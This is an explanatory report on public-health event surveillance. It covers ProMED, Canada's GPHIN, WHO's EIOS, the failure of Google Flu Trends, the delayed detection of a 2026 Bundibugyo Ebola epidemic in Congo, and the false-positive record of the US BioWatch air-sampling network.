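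On 10 February 2003, ProMED posted a question from a reader who had heard that people were dying of an unknown illness in Guangzhou, China. China reported the outbreak, later named SARS, to the WHO the next day. *Note from the editors* (2020), in *Eurosurveillance*, reports that ProMED was early again on 30 December 2019, when it asked for information about undiagnosed pneumonia in Wuhan a day before the WHO's office in China learned of the cases. The moderator added that the social media activity resembled the rumours before SARS.

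A day's lead is short, but these posts also made the outbreaks public, so other governments could ask about them. It is harder to say how often such posts are wrong. *Early Detection of Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* (Rolland, Lazarus and colleagues, 2020) found 371 reports of undiagnosed disease on ProMED from 2007 to 2018, of which only 34% later received a diagnosis. The other two thirds may have been false alarms, or they may have described real illnesses that no laboratory ever identified.

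Volunteers can sometimes settle a rumour without waiting for an official answer. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats* describes EpiCore, a network of volunteer health workers who answer questions about reports from their region. In October 2020, media in South Sudan reported three sudden deaths with bleeding, which raised fears of Ebola. The volunteers confirmed the deaths and learned that the families had buried the bodies before anyone took samples. But three more patients with similar symptoms had tested negative for Ebola and related viruses, which made Ebola unlikely.

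ProMED's labels protect its credibility only if it also follows up, and it does publish corrections. On 5 October 2026 its home page, *Protecting Global Health, One Alert at a Time*, listed a post in Russian about a fatal pneumonia in the Irkutsk region that doctors had suspected was plague but that turned out not to be.

ProMED's finances have been a bigger threat to it than its errors. In July 2023 its parent body, the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), admitted in *Important Updates to ProMED* (2023) that the service was in "dire financial straits". A campaign to raise $1 million had brought in $20,000. The society closed ProMED's Twitter feed, limited searches of the archive to the previous month and announced paid subscriptions. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023) reported that 21 of the 38 paid editors and moderators went on strike in August and called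 for ProMED to find a new host organisation.

ProMED survived and is still run by the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID). In April 2025 it launched a new website and moved to paid subscriptions. ISID's *31 Years Strong and Still Growing* acknowledges that the change upset many users. ProMED now has 30 moderators in 24 countries.

### Canada's network and the missing alerts

Canada built the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) with the WHO in the late 1990s. Software gathered news in several languages around the clock, and government analysts sent alerts about the most worrying reports to subscribers, including the WHO and foreign health agencies. For several years it was probably the most important system of its kind. GPHIN was the first to pick up more than half of the 578 outbreaks that the WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001.

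The alerts later became rarer as managers at the Public Health Agency of Canada required more senior approval for them. After one in May 2019, GPHIN issued no more until August 2020. Its analysts noticed the Wuhan pneumonia and included it in their daily report to Canadian officials on 31 December 2019, but they issued no international alert.

Canada's Auditor General criticised this in March 2021. She also found that the agency's risk assessment method was not designed to consider how a pandemic might develop, and that the agency rated the danger to Canada as low until mid-March 2020. Later in 2021, an independent review panel reported no evidence that GPHIN had missed an earlier signal from Wuhan, but it criticised the unclear rules on who could issue an alert and for what purpose.

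The missing alert for COVID-19 probably did little harm, because ProMED's readers already had the news. The approval rule was still a bad one, because every added signature takes time and senior officials have more to lose from a false alarm than from silence about a distant outbreak that may not spread.

### Who may publish, and on what evidence

Unlike ProMED and GPHIN, EIOS is a shared tool and issues no public warnings of its own. Governments use it for their own surveillance, while the WHO publishes through separate channels. The WHO launched version 2.0 in October 2025, adding new sources and artificial intelligence functions. More than 110 member states used EIOS at the time, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*, and over 125 did a year later.

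| | Who decides to publish | Evidence they require | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMED | Expert moderators | A plausible report, labelled if unconfirmed | Subscribers, who pay under the 2025 model |
| GPHIN before the pandemic | Analysts, later with senior approval | An analyst's judgement that the report matters | Subscribing health agencies |
| WHO, with EIOS as a source | WHO staff | Usually confirmation from the country | Governments first, the public for some events |

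These differences are useful. A health ministry that closes a market because of a report wants the WHO's level of proof, but a hospital that only asks patients where they have travelled can act on a ProMED post. The early rumour also gives the WHO something to ask the government about. Replacing all three systems with one would save some duplicated work, but a single approval rule or budget cut could then stop every early report.

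### Do the scanners gain time?

Evaluations of EIOS are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. South Korea's disease control agency used it to screen nearly 100,000 media articles between June and October 2023 and found 425 events. According to the EIOS newsletter, eight of them (under 2%) turned up an average of 20 days before official postings, a long lead in an epidemic.

The Pan American Health Organization, the WHO's office for the Americas, compared 17 countries before and after it trained their staff to use EIOS. PAHO (2025) reports that the share of events that national authorities were first to detect and report rose from 68% to 85%. Reporting became faster too:

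| Use of EIOS after training | Reporting time before | Reporting time after |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 14 days | 11 days |
| Moderate | 27 days | 19 days |
| Ad hoc | 13 days | 7 days |

EIOS probably helped, but the comparison between countries cannot show by how much. PAHO treats the results as confirmation that EIOS works, but the countries that used it only occasionally improved by the largest proportion, which would be odd if the software were the main cause. Each country also chose how much to use it, and the trainings ran from 2019 to 2023, when the pandemic led many ministries to strengthen their surveillance anyway.

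Scanning also cannot find an outbreak that has left no public trace. Jean Louis and colleagues credit artificial intelligence systems with early warnings of COVID-19. *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* describes a search for reports from before the official notification. It found 11 reports of pneumonia from the last three months of 2019, compared with 12 from the same months of 2018. One of the 2019 reports described a serious pneumonia of unknown cause in November in Hubei, Wuhan's province. A person who already knew what to look for could recognise it, but a program that watched for a rise in the number of reports would not have raised an alert.

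False positives are the other common complaint about event-based surveillance. Jean Louis and colleagues list them, along with data overload, among its main weaknesses, and expect machine learning to reduce them. The WHO's office for the Western Pacific already uses artificial intelligence to scan about 10,000 items a week. In 2025 it identified close to 2,000 signals and managed 81 new events, according to WHO's *Surveillance in emergencies*, so people still had to deal with about 25 signals for every event.

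A stricter filter would reduce that workload, but it might also discard real outbreaks without anyone easily noticing. Analysts could check for this by reading a random sample of the rejected items each month. Few systems seem to collect such evidence. Exemplars in Global Health's *Cross-Country Synthesis*, a study of warning systems in Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Vietnam, found that evaluators usually measure how quickly officials detect and respond to outbreaks, and much less often how early or accurate the forecasts were.

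### The failure of Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the standard example of how a model can go wrong without regular checks. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate influenza in the United States from searches, a week or two faster than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with past CDC data on visits to doctors and kept the 45 that, in combination, fitted the data best.

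With so many candidate search terms, some will match the flu season by coincidence. Searches about high-school basketball, for instance, also peak in winter. The model underestimated the first wave of H1N1 in spring 2009, which came outside the usual season. Google revised it, but in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached about twice the CDC's.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and three colleagues, examined the errors in Google's flu estimates. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's figures was more accurate, even though those figures were already a couple of weeks old. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related terms, and this altered what people searched for even when no more of them were ill. Google never published the full list of search terms it used for the estimates,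 so outsiders could not easily find the fault. It stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Searches did contain useful information, since Lazer and colleagues got better results by combining Google's estimates with the CDC's data. The errors lasted so long because Google did not keep correcting its model against the weekly figures. A filter for outbreak news is harder to correct this way because there is no official list of all real outbreaks to check it against two weeks later.

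### The delay before anyone writes anything down

Many outbreaks go undetected for more than a week, as the 7-1-7 results in the first section showed. Scanning can shorten only part of that delay, because someone must first notice that something is wrong.

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7‑1‑7 bottleneck insights* (2025) analysed 500 obstacles in 148 outbreaks in 18 countries. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. This happened in 28% of outbreaks, more than twice as often as the next most common obstacle. It occurred mostly in primary care, where a nurse who sees fever every day has little reason to think of Ebola.

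Resolve to Save Lives has tried sending mentors to clinics every month. At 31 of the clinics, staff recorded 207 confirmed cases of priority diseases, detected 90% of them within seven days and reported all of them within one day. In Uganda, the 19 districts with the programme, 14% of the total, produced 57% of the country's alerts, with fewer false alarms. More alerts usually bring more false alarms, so this suggests that the programme improved judgement as well as willingness to report.

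For 174 mpox cases in Sierra Leone, clinics in the programme detected 83% within seven days, only slightly more than the 79% detected elsewhere. The organisation is also evaluating its own project. Only 26% of the clinics that recorded cases had everything in place to handle more patients. A course taken on mobile phones may be easier to expand. It cost about $3 per health worker, compared with $61 for training in person, and raised scores on a knowledge test by 26% on average. The test did not measure whether those workers later recognised more outbreaks.

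In October 2026 the WHO set a much more ambitious goal, that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand an emerging health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. It announced the goal on the 12th at the World Health Summit in Berlin, as part of a five-year strategy for its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, which runs EIOS (Down To Earth, 2026).

How difficult this goal is depends on what "appearance" means. If time is counted from the first news report, a good scanning system can already come close. If it is counted from when the first patient falls ill, as under 7-1-7, the goal is unachievable for most diseases, because many patients take longer than a day to see a doctor, and a laboratory then has to identify the cause before anyone can understand the threat. The announcement that allAfrica carried does not define the term, so the WHO could meet the target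 while outbreaks still spread undetected for weeks.

### Money and the right to publish

ProMED accepts anonymous reports and describes itself as free from government censorship. This independence is valuable when a government is hiding an outbreak, but it also means that no government feels obliged to fund ProMED. According to ISID, ProMED's traditional funders switched to funding individual projects because they assumed governments and international bodies would cover the running costs. ISID has paid those costs since 1999 and wants income that doesn't come from donors. Subscriptions provide it, but they reduce ProMED's credibility because fewer outsiders can read the posts and judge how often they were right.

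GPHIN had secure public funding, but its managers could stop its alerts. The WHO relies on its member states for funding and for help verifying signals, but under the International Health Regulations it can sometimes share what it learns without a government's consent.

The WHO has much less money for this work than it expected. In May 2025 its members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than first proposed, and the WHO later cut roughly a quarter of its workforce. The United States, long its largest funder, completed its withdrawal on 22 January 2026. A year earlier, the CDC had told its staff to stop working with the WHO, which cut off an important source of outside expertise. The WHO's *Protecting lives everywhere* (2026) describes "severe funding constraints" on its emergency work in 2025.

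The published counts do not show how much detection has suffered. The WHO still screened more than 600,000 raw signals a week in the summer of 2026. It verified eight new events in the three weeks in the table, compared with an average of seven a week in 2023, but the older figure may include events that governments reported themselves, and three weeks is a short period. Cuts are more likely to affect verification than scanning, because software can read another million articles at little extra cost, while checking a rumour requires staff to make enquiries, for example by phoning the district hospital.

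Saad Duque and colleagues think a more lasting difficulty is persuading governments to pay for work whose successes are mostly invisible. In 2024, before the American withdrawal, they listed the lack of secure long-term funding among the system's weaknesses.

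## The 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic, from first signals to the alarm

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo announced an outbreak of Ebola disease in Ituri, a north-eastern province bordering Uganda and South Sudan. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire species that causes most Ebola outbreaks. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for it. The WHO declared an international emergency two days after the announcement, a much shorter gap than in 2014 or 2018–19, but the virus had probably been spreading for two or three months by then. By the end of November it had killed more than 6,000 people in Congo.

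### The timeline and its disputed dates

In *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, Akem and Oben (2026) used official reports to reconstruct the weeks around the announcement. The table adds earlier events that became known later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February or March | The virus probably passes from an animal to a person |
| 9 March–22 April | BEACON, an outbreak-scanning network, publishes four reports of unexplained illness in the region |
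| 30 March | Deaths have begun to frighten people in Mongbwalu, a mining area of Ituri |
| 24 April | A health worker, the earliest patient investigators have identified, falls ill |
| 30 April | Field tests in Bunia, Ituri's capital, are negative for the Zaire species |
| 5 May | The WHO learns of an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu |
| 8 May | The province receives an official alert |
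| 14 May | The national laboratory in Kinshasa finds an Ebola virus other than Zaire in 8 of 13 samples |
| 15 May | Sequencing identifies Bundibugyo virus; Congo declares an outbreak and Uganda confirms an imported case |
| 17 May | The WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern |

Sources disagree on several of these dates. WHO's first notice on the outbreak (2026) gives both 24 and 25 April for the health worker's first symptoms. *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say* (Magome, 2026) reports that Congo's health minister dated the death to 24 April, while the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) dated it to 27 April. In PBS's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency*, Africa CDC describes the first known patient as a 59-year-old man. A man who later died in Kampala was the same age, so someone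 may have confused the two. *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa* (Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew) reports that officials at a WHO briefing dated the first confirmed death to 20 April, before the health worker fell ill. WHO's first notice dates the international emergency to 16 May, but the formal declaration, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), is dated 17 May.

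A more important disagreement is over how the outbreak in Mongbwalu began. The health minister thought it might have started from the health worker's body, which relatives took there for burial. But a Red Cross report quoted in allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) describes widespread fear there since 30 March, after a series of deaths with fever, nosebleeds and vomiting. No laboratory has shown that the people who died had Bundibugyo virus. If they did, the virus was killing people in Mongbwalu almost four weeks before the supposed first patient fell ill.

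Genetic evidence also suggests an earlier start. Viruses accumulate mutations at a roughly steady rate, so the differences between samples indicate how long ago they had a common ancestor. *Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus, 2026* (Pačes and Liegertová, 2026) reviews an analysis of 139 genomes by the national laboratory and its partners, which placed the common ancestor on 8 or 15 March, depending on the model, with a margin of error reaching back to early February. The first human infection could have been earlier still, because infections whose descendants nobody sampled leave no trace in the genomes.

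On 10 August the WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Janabi, told reporters that the outbreak may have begun in February, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may have begun in February* (2026). Using a separate model, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also found a start in mid-to-late February plausible, and a start in late April hard to reconcile with the size of the epidemic. Pačes and Liegertová conclude that a February start is credible but not established.

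The growth rate allows a rough check of the start date. The genomes suggest that infections doubled every 11.7 days. At that rate, growing from one case to the 246 suspected cases of 15 May takes about eight doublings, or 93 days, which suggests a start around 11 February. But the estimated doubling time ranges from 6.8 to 17.5 days, which would put the start anywhere between late December and late March.

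The start date greatly affects the 7-1-7 score, which allows seven days for detection. Detection on 5 May took 11 days counted from 24 April, but about 80 days counted from mid-February.

### What a negative test should have meant

Ituri's provincial laboratory tested its first 20 samples with GeneXpert, a compact machine that many African countries rely on to diagnose Ebola. All were negative because the machine's Ebola cartridge is designed to detect only the Zaire species, not Bundibugyo. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the result may have made doctors suspect Ebola less and illnesses such as malaria more.

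An example with invented numbers shows how much a negative test should have lowered suspicion of Ebola. Suppose that of 100 clusters of fever, bleeding and deaths, 40 are caused by Zaire virus, 10 by Bundibugyo virus and 50 by other illnesses. The test detects 95% of Zaire infections and no Bundibugyo infections, and never gives a false positive. It will then be negative for 2 of the Zaire clusters, all 10 of the Bundibugyo clusters and all 50 of the others. Of these 62 clusters, 12 (19%) are Ebola, compared with 50% before testing.

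| Cause | Before the test | After a negative result | After a negative result, if doctors think the test covers every species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaire virus | 40% | 3% | 4% |
| Bundibugyo virus | 10% | 16% | 1% |
| Either form of Ebola | 50% | 19% | 5% |
| Another illness | 50% | 81% | 95% |

The negative result makes Bundibugyo virus more likely than before, because it nearly rules out the main alternative form of Ebola. A doctor who misunderstands the test would conclude the opposite, and after twenty negative samples would be almost certain that the cluster was not Ebola. The true chance of Ebola would still be at least 10 in 60, or about 17%, however many samples tested negative.

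These results depend on the starting numbers. Bundibugyo virus caused only one of Congo's 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks. If doctors had assumed the same proportion here, a negative test should have lowered the chance of Ebola from 50% to about 10%. More negative tests could not have lowered it below about 6%, which is still above the 5% warning threshold in the first section's example. For a single patient with an ordinary fever, who was unlikely to have Ebola in the first place, one negative result could reasonably have been enough to rule it out.

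Four health workers died in Mongbwalu within four days, which made the cluster there very unusual. Bundibugyo virus was also a more plausible cause in Ituri than in Congo as a whole, because scientists first identified it in neighbouring Uganda in 2007 and Congo's 2012 outbreak was in the former province that then included Ituri. According to Akem and Oben, early samples were negative for malaria, cholera, plague, mpox and COVID-19. Each result ruled out a less alarming explanation and should have raised suspicion of an unusual Ebola virus.

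Officials continued the investigation and sent samples to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, which used a test for the wider virus family and had a genetic sequence within 16 hours. On 22 May, WHO told governments in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) that GeneXpert could not detect the virus.

### BEACON's four signals

BEACON, the Biothreats Emergence, Analysis, and Communications Network, is a public outbreak-scanning service based at Boston University. After Congo's announcement its staff went back through their reports for March and April. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, describe four that resembled viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of severe illnesses that includes Ebola:

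| Date | Place | Illness | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Beni, in North Kivu, Congo | One suspected Ebola case | None made public |
| 10 March | Bokila, in Kasaï, Congo | One death after vomiting blood; several other people with similar symptoms | Negative for Ebola, according to unofficial reports |
| 30 March | Mpanda, Burundi, near the Congolese border | 35 cases and 5 deaths | Negative for Ebola, Marburg and more than 200 pathogens |
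| 22 April | Kapoeta East, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola, Marburg and two other viruses |

Investigators looked into all four, but no authority publicly named a cause. Bhadelia and colleagues want laboratories to examine them again, both for a possible link to the Bundibugyo epidemic and because each might be a separate danger. They do not claim that any of the four belonged to the epidemic.

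Hindsight is a large part of why the four reports listed before the 15 May announcement look like a build-up that someone should have noticed. None of them came from Ituri, where about 80% of the cases have occurred, and Kasaï is far from the other three places. Someone who had followed up all four in April might still not have looked in Mongbwalu.

The researchers also searched the two months before an epidemic they already knew about. They say that undiagnosed clusters are common in the region, but their paper doesn't report how many occurred in months that were not followed by an epidemic. Four clusters in two months is a rate of 24 a year. If only one of those 24 marked the start of a major epidemic, a service that raised an alarm for every cluster would have a false alarm ratio of 96%.

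Such a ratio would be far too high to justify closing borders, but not too high to justify sending a few blood samples to a better laboratory. An unexplained cluster with a negative Ebola test may still be a form of Ebola that the test doesn't detect. This is less likely for the Burundian cluster, where laboratories looked much more widely and no new cases appeared beyond the first group. The public record contains no test result for the suspected case in Beni.

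### The largest Ebola outbreak at its announcement

When Congo announced the outbreak, Africa CDC counted 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths, while the WHO counted 80 deaths. The online magazine Think Global Health (2026) compared the outbreak with five others and reported that, by either count, no earlier Ebola outbreak had been so large when it became public. The West African outbreak was about a fifth of that size when it became public in March 2014, and it went on to infect more than 28,600 people.

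On the day it was announced, the 2026 outbreak was already about four times as large as each of two earlier Congolese outbreaks had been by its end. The Bundibugyo outbreak of 2012 ended with 59 cases, and the Zaire ebolavirus outbreak in Kasaï in 2025 ended with 64.

The true number of cases was probably higher than the 246 suspected, even though some of these patients had other illnesses and the laboratory had confirmed only eight infections. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that Congo had already had 400 to 800 cases by 17 May, and they could not rule out more than 1,000.

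### Why detection took so long

The narrow test is the best-documented cause of delay, but it probably explains only a small part of the epidemic's growth. About two weeks passed between the negative field tests and the result from Kinshasa, enough for infections to multiply by about 2.3 at a doubling time of 11.7 days. If the outbreak began with one case in February, it had already grown about a hundredfold before the first known Ebola test in Ituri. Some earlier patients may have had the same misleading result without anyone publishing it, in which case the test did more harm than this estimate implies.

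For most of the hidden period, the outbreak seems to have gone undetected mainly because health workers did not suspect Ebola. The WHO and Africa CDC both drew this conclusion, and Janabi said doctors may have mistaken some early infections for malaria or typhoid. Failure by health workers to suspect the disease is also the most common obstacle to detection in the 7-1-7 Alliance's data. Residents of Mongbwalu seem to have recognised sooner that something was wrong. The fear that the Red Cross describes came five weeks before the alert of 5 May, which began with posts on social media. Africa CDC counted 50 deaths by the time of the alert.

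Conflict made every step harder. Ituri had more than 270,000 displaced people, and fighting restricted surveillance teams and the transport of samples. Sending samples across the country to Kinshasa is slow even in peacetime. Yet the 2018–20 epidemic began in the same war-torn region, and Congo announced it when it was much smaller. That epidemic was caused by the Zaire species, which the local machines could detect. The comparison suggests that the test mattered, but foreign aid had also changed, so we can't isolate the test's effect.

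In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and ended about 83% of its programmes. These had paid for community surveillance and sample transport in eastern Congo. Mirugwe (2026) argues in *The cost of blind spots* that the closure probably slowed detection, but concedes that the evidence is circumstantial. The cuts plausibly contributed to the delay, but nobody can yet estimate by how much, because no published data show which posts or laboratory contracts in Ituri disappeared. Mirugwe also thinks the delay was well outside the historical range, citing a study of African outbreaks from 2017 to 2019. But in that study, the middle half of outbreaks took between 2 and 28 days to detect, and the 20 days from the health worker's first symptoms to the laboratory result fit within that range. The delay would be exceptional only if the outbreak had started much earlier.

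The WHO knew of the deaths on 5 May but chose to wait for confirmation. It made no public announcement until 15 May, by which time infections had probably grown by another 80%. The wait also mattered in Uganda. On 11 May a private hospital in Kampala admitted a severely ill man who had travelled from Congo. He died three days later, and Ugandan authorities confirmed the virus only on 15 May, the day of Congo's announcement. His driver was among Uganda's later cases.

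A notice on 5 May that health workers in Ituri were dying of an unknown illness, even one that didn't name Ebola, might have led the hospital to isolate the patient at once. ProMED routinely publishes unconfirmed reports of this kind.

### A declaration before the committee met

Tedros declared the emergency early on Sunday 17 May without first convening an Emergency Committee. He called this the first time a Director-General had done so, in remarks that WHO (2026) published three days later. The record supports him, since a committee had met before each of the eight earlier declarations. This time he consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda. He also decided that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, the new higher level. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with both decisions.

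Skipping the committee saved two days. At the estimated doubling time, infections grow by about 13% in two days, so the gain was very small compared with the months already lost. The formal recommendations to governments still did not come until 22 May, although the WHO had issued interim advice with the declaration.

The decision was also much easier than those of 2014 and 2019. A laboratory had confirmed a deadly virus in two countries, so the risk of a false alarm was low, and the WHO reported no objection from either government. Officials faced the harder choice on 5 May, when they had a cluster of deaths but no diagnosis.

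### What the declaration achieved

The declaration drew quick promises of help from the United States, Britain, Germany and the Gates Foundation, but on 28 May Africa CDC alleged that early pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million within a week. The WHO approved the first Bundibugyo test for emergency use on 2 July, and the number of laboratories in Congo able to detect the virus grew from one or two to more than two dozen by November.

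Other countries have mostly contained the cases that reached them. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reports that Uganda ended its outbreak in late August with 20 cases and two deaths. Uganda had activated its emergency measures before the WHO's declaration, so its success is better evidence for the value of a prepared health ministry than for the value of the international alarm. Nigeria confirmed one case in October, a traveller whose 62 contacts all completed quarantine.

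The epidemic kept growing in Congo. The autumn counts come from The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026), which cites the WHO and the European Union's disease agency, and Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026), which cites the WHO.

| Date | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths | New cases per week since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | 125 | 17 | – | Akem and Oben |
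| 17 June | 896 | 234 | 257 | Bhadelia and colleagues |
| 7 August | 4,209 | 1,916 | 455 | Xinhua |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 | 548 | The Rio Times |
| 16 November | 11,504 | 5,630 | 468 | The Rio Times |
| 29 November | 12,366 | 6,082 | 464 | Infokava |

The early rows partly reflect a backlog of untested samples. The later rows show that the epidemic stopped growing exponentially in the summer. If cases had kept doubling every 11.7 days after 7 August, Congo would have had more than three million by the end of November. Instead, it has had roughly 500 new cases a week for months. This is a large improvement on the spring, but the epidemic is still far from under control.

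The response has worked best in the places where it began. UN agencies and Africa CDC said in a joint statement, published in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), that responders have halted rapid transmission in most of the early centres, including Mongbwalu, and that new cases in Bunia have halved. But the virus has reached eight provinces, and six months after the alarm health workers are still finding most infections late. Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, said on 15 November that more than 80% of new cases were people who were not on the lists of known contacts. About two thirds of deaths occur outside treatment centres.

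An international declaration can do little about attacks on hospitals, armed conflict or a shortage of funding. On 21 May attackers burned two treatment tents at Rwampara hospital with six patients inside the facility. In late November fighting trapped WHO-supported health workers in a maternity ward near Mongbwalu for more than 24 hours, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). The WHO puts the cost of the next six months of the response at $1.576 billion, more than five times the pledges that Africa CDC said remained in May.

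Responders also had no vaccine. On 20 May the WHO expected the most promising candidate to take up to nine months to reach clinical trials. Patients' contacts reportedly began receiving an experimental vaccine on 30 November, when Congo already had more than 12,000 confirmed cases. Urgent work on vaccines had started only after the laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus, so the months of undetected spread delayed that work too.

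## BioWatch, the US network of air sensors for biological attacks

BioWatch is a network of air samplers in more than 30 US cities. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in 2003 to detect a biological attack before victims fall ill. Its laboratory tests were too broad, unlike the field test in Ituri, which came back negative because it covered only one species of Ebola virus. The BioWatch tests also reacted to harmless relatives of the bacteria officials were looking for. From 2003 to 2014, the laboratories declared 149 positive results, none of which came from an attack.

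### From an air filter to a decision

In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five of them died. President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in his 2003 State of the Union address, and within 80 days the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had samplers in 20 metropolitan areas, using equipment adapted from other air monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recounts this history in *Biosurveillance* (2015) and says the rapid deployment left too little time for testing.

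About 600 samplers draw air through filters. Staff usually collect each filter once a day and take it to a public health laboratory, which tests it for the DNA of a few dangerous organisms. The laboratory uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. If the screening test is positive, the laboratory runs several more tests for other stretches of the same organism's DNA. If those are positive too, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result". A local committee of health officials, first responders and others then decides whether the public is in danger and what to do.

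| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Sampling the air | Up to 24 hours |
| Collecting the filter and taking it to the laboratory | Up to 4 hours |
| Laboratory tests | Up to 8 hours |
| Conference calls | The national call usually follows the local one by 1–2 hours |
| Further checks, release of stockpiled drugs, distribution | Varies from city to city |

A positive result comes 12 to 36 hours after a sampler captures the organism. The time it takes to distribute drugs can matter more than the time it takes to detect an attack. GAO cites a model of an anthrax attack by Wein and Craft in which detection after two days, followed by ten days of drug distribution, led to more deaths than detection after five days, followed by two days of distribution. A city that cut its plans for distributing drugs to pay for faster sensors could therefore have more deaths.

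### 149 positives and no attack

The number of positive results varied widely, from 4 in 2005 to 31 in 2007, and later fell from 23 in 2010 to 5 in 2012, with none in 2013 or 2014. GAO reports that most were for *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia, and that experts attribute these to a related bacterium that lives in the environment and does not cause disease. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common such relatives were. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had noted in *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011) that none of the positives up to then had any link to bioterrorism or human illness.

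In 2011 and 2012 DHS changed the tests to reduce these results. The last change introduced a test that distinguishes the dangerous *Francisella* from its harmless relatives. The timing suggests that the changes worked, but GAO did not analyse how much of the fall they explain. The National Academies do not expect a permanent solution, because microbes keep evolving and new relatives will turn up.

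No attack has taken place where BioWatch could have detected one, so the only evidence on whether the network would work comes from trials with harmless or killed organisms and from computer models. GAO concluded that DHS could not say with any defined certainty which attacks the network would reliably detect. DHS officials admitted that in 12 years they had not set the technical requirements needed to judge this, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). But in its formal reply to GAO, DHS insisted that its models already linked the sensors' performance to the number of people protected.

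### Were they false alarms?

US CDC officials call the 149 results false positives. The Los Angeles Times, in a passage that OODA Loop reprinted, wrote that "numerous false alarms" had exasperated health officials. DHS claimed "proven operational success" in detecting airborne organisms of public concern.

These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because a test can correctly detect DNA when there has been no attack. In most of the 149 cases, the stretches of DNA were on the filter but came from a harmless species. A test could also correctly identify a dangerous species that lives naturally in the area. The laboratory could count this second case as a success, but the committee that has to decide whether to medicate a city would count both as false alarms if it took the result as a warning of an attack.

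DHS built BioWatch to warn of attacks, and by that standard all 149 positive results were false alarms. GAO points out that a positive result does not necessarily mean an attack has occurred, which is a fair defence of the laboratories. Better tests can tell a dangerous species from its relatives. But when the dangerous species is present, no DNA test can show whether a person released it or the wind blew it off a field, so officials also need to know what is normally in the air.

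### What a positive result was worth

Six hundred samplers emptied once a day produce 219,000 samples a year, or about 2.6 million in 12 years, though the true total is somewhat lower because the network started smaller. With 149 false positives, the false-positive rate was about one in 17,600 samples, or 0.006%, which would be very low for a medical test.

It was still far too high for an event as rare as a biological attack. Assume one attack every 30 years, and assume that the network always detects it. Both figures are invented, and the second is generous. The chance that a given positive result is the attack then depends on how many false positives the laboratories produce in the meantime:

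| False positives per year | False positives in 30 years | Chance that a positive is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4 (the average for 2003–2014) | 373 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 3% |
| One every 10 years | 3 | 25% |
| One every 30 years | 1 | 50% |

The laboratories would have to produce no more than one false positive in about 6.6 million samples for a positive result to have an even chance of indicating an attack.

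BioWatch always had a second step, but its two steps were less independent than those in the first section's screening example. Both tested for DNA, and until late 2011 both used tests that the CDC had developed. A harmless relative that shared enough DNA with the target could test positive in both. The newer screening tests detect different stretches of DNA, which makes the two steps more independent.

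The two years without a positive result suggest that a positive is now considerably more likely to be an attack than before. At the old average, the laboratories would have produced about 25 false positives in that time. But two years without one are also consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5 a year, and at that rate a positive result would still have only a 2% chance of being an attack.

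### How officials treated a positive

After a positive result, officials hold local and national conference calls, review what is known about current threats, and order more laboratory work. They may also have a laboratory culture the organism to find out whether it is alive and whether antibiotics will kill it. One official told a National Academies workshop that he takes an extra hour to make his own assessment before any national call. Officials did not give antibiotics to a city's population in any of the 149 cases.

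At a 2009 Sandia National Laboratories workshop, most health officials thought that drastic action on a false result would cost them the public's trust. The National Academies' *Technologies to Enable Autonomous Detection for BioWatch* (2014) makes confidence in the results a condition for any automated successor. In testimony summarised by Security Magazine, DHS acknowledged that fitting the sensors into the public health response was a work in progress.

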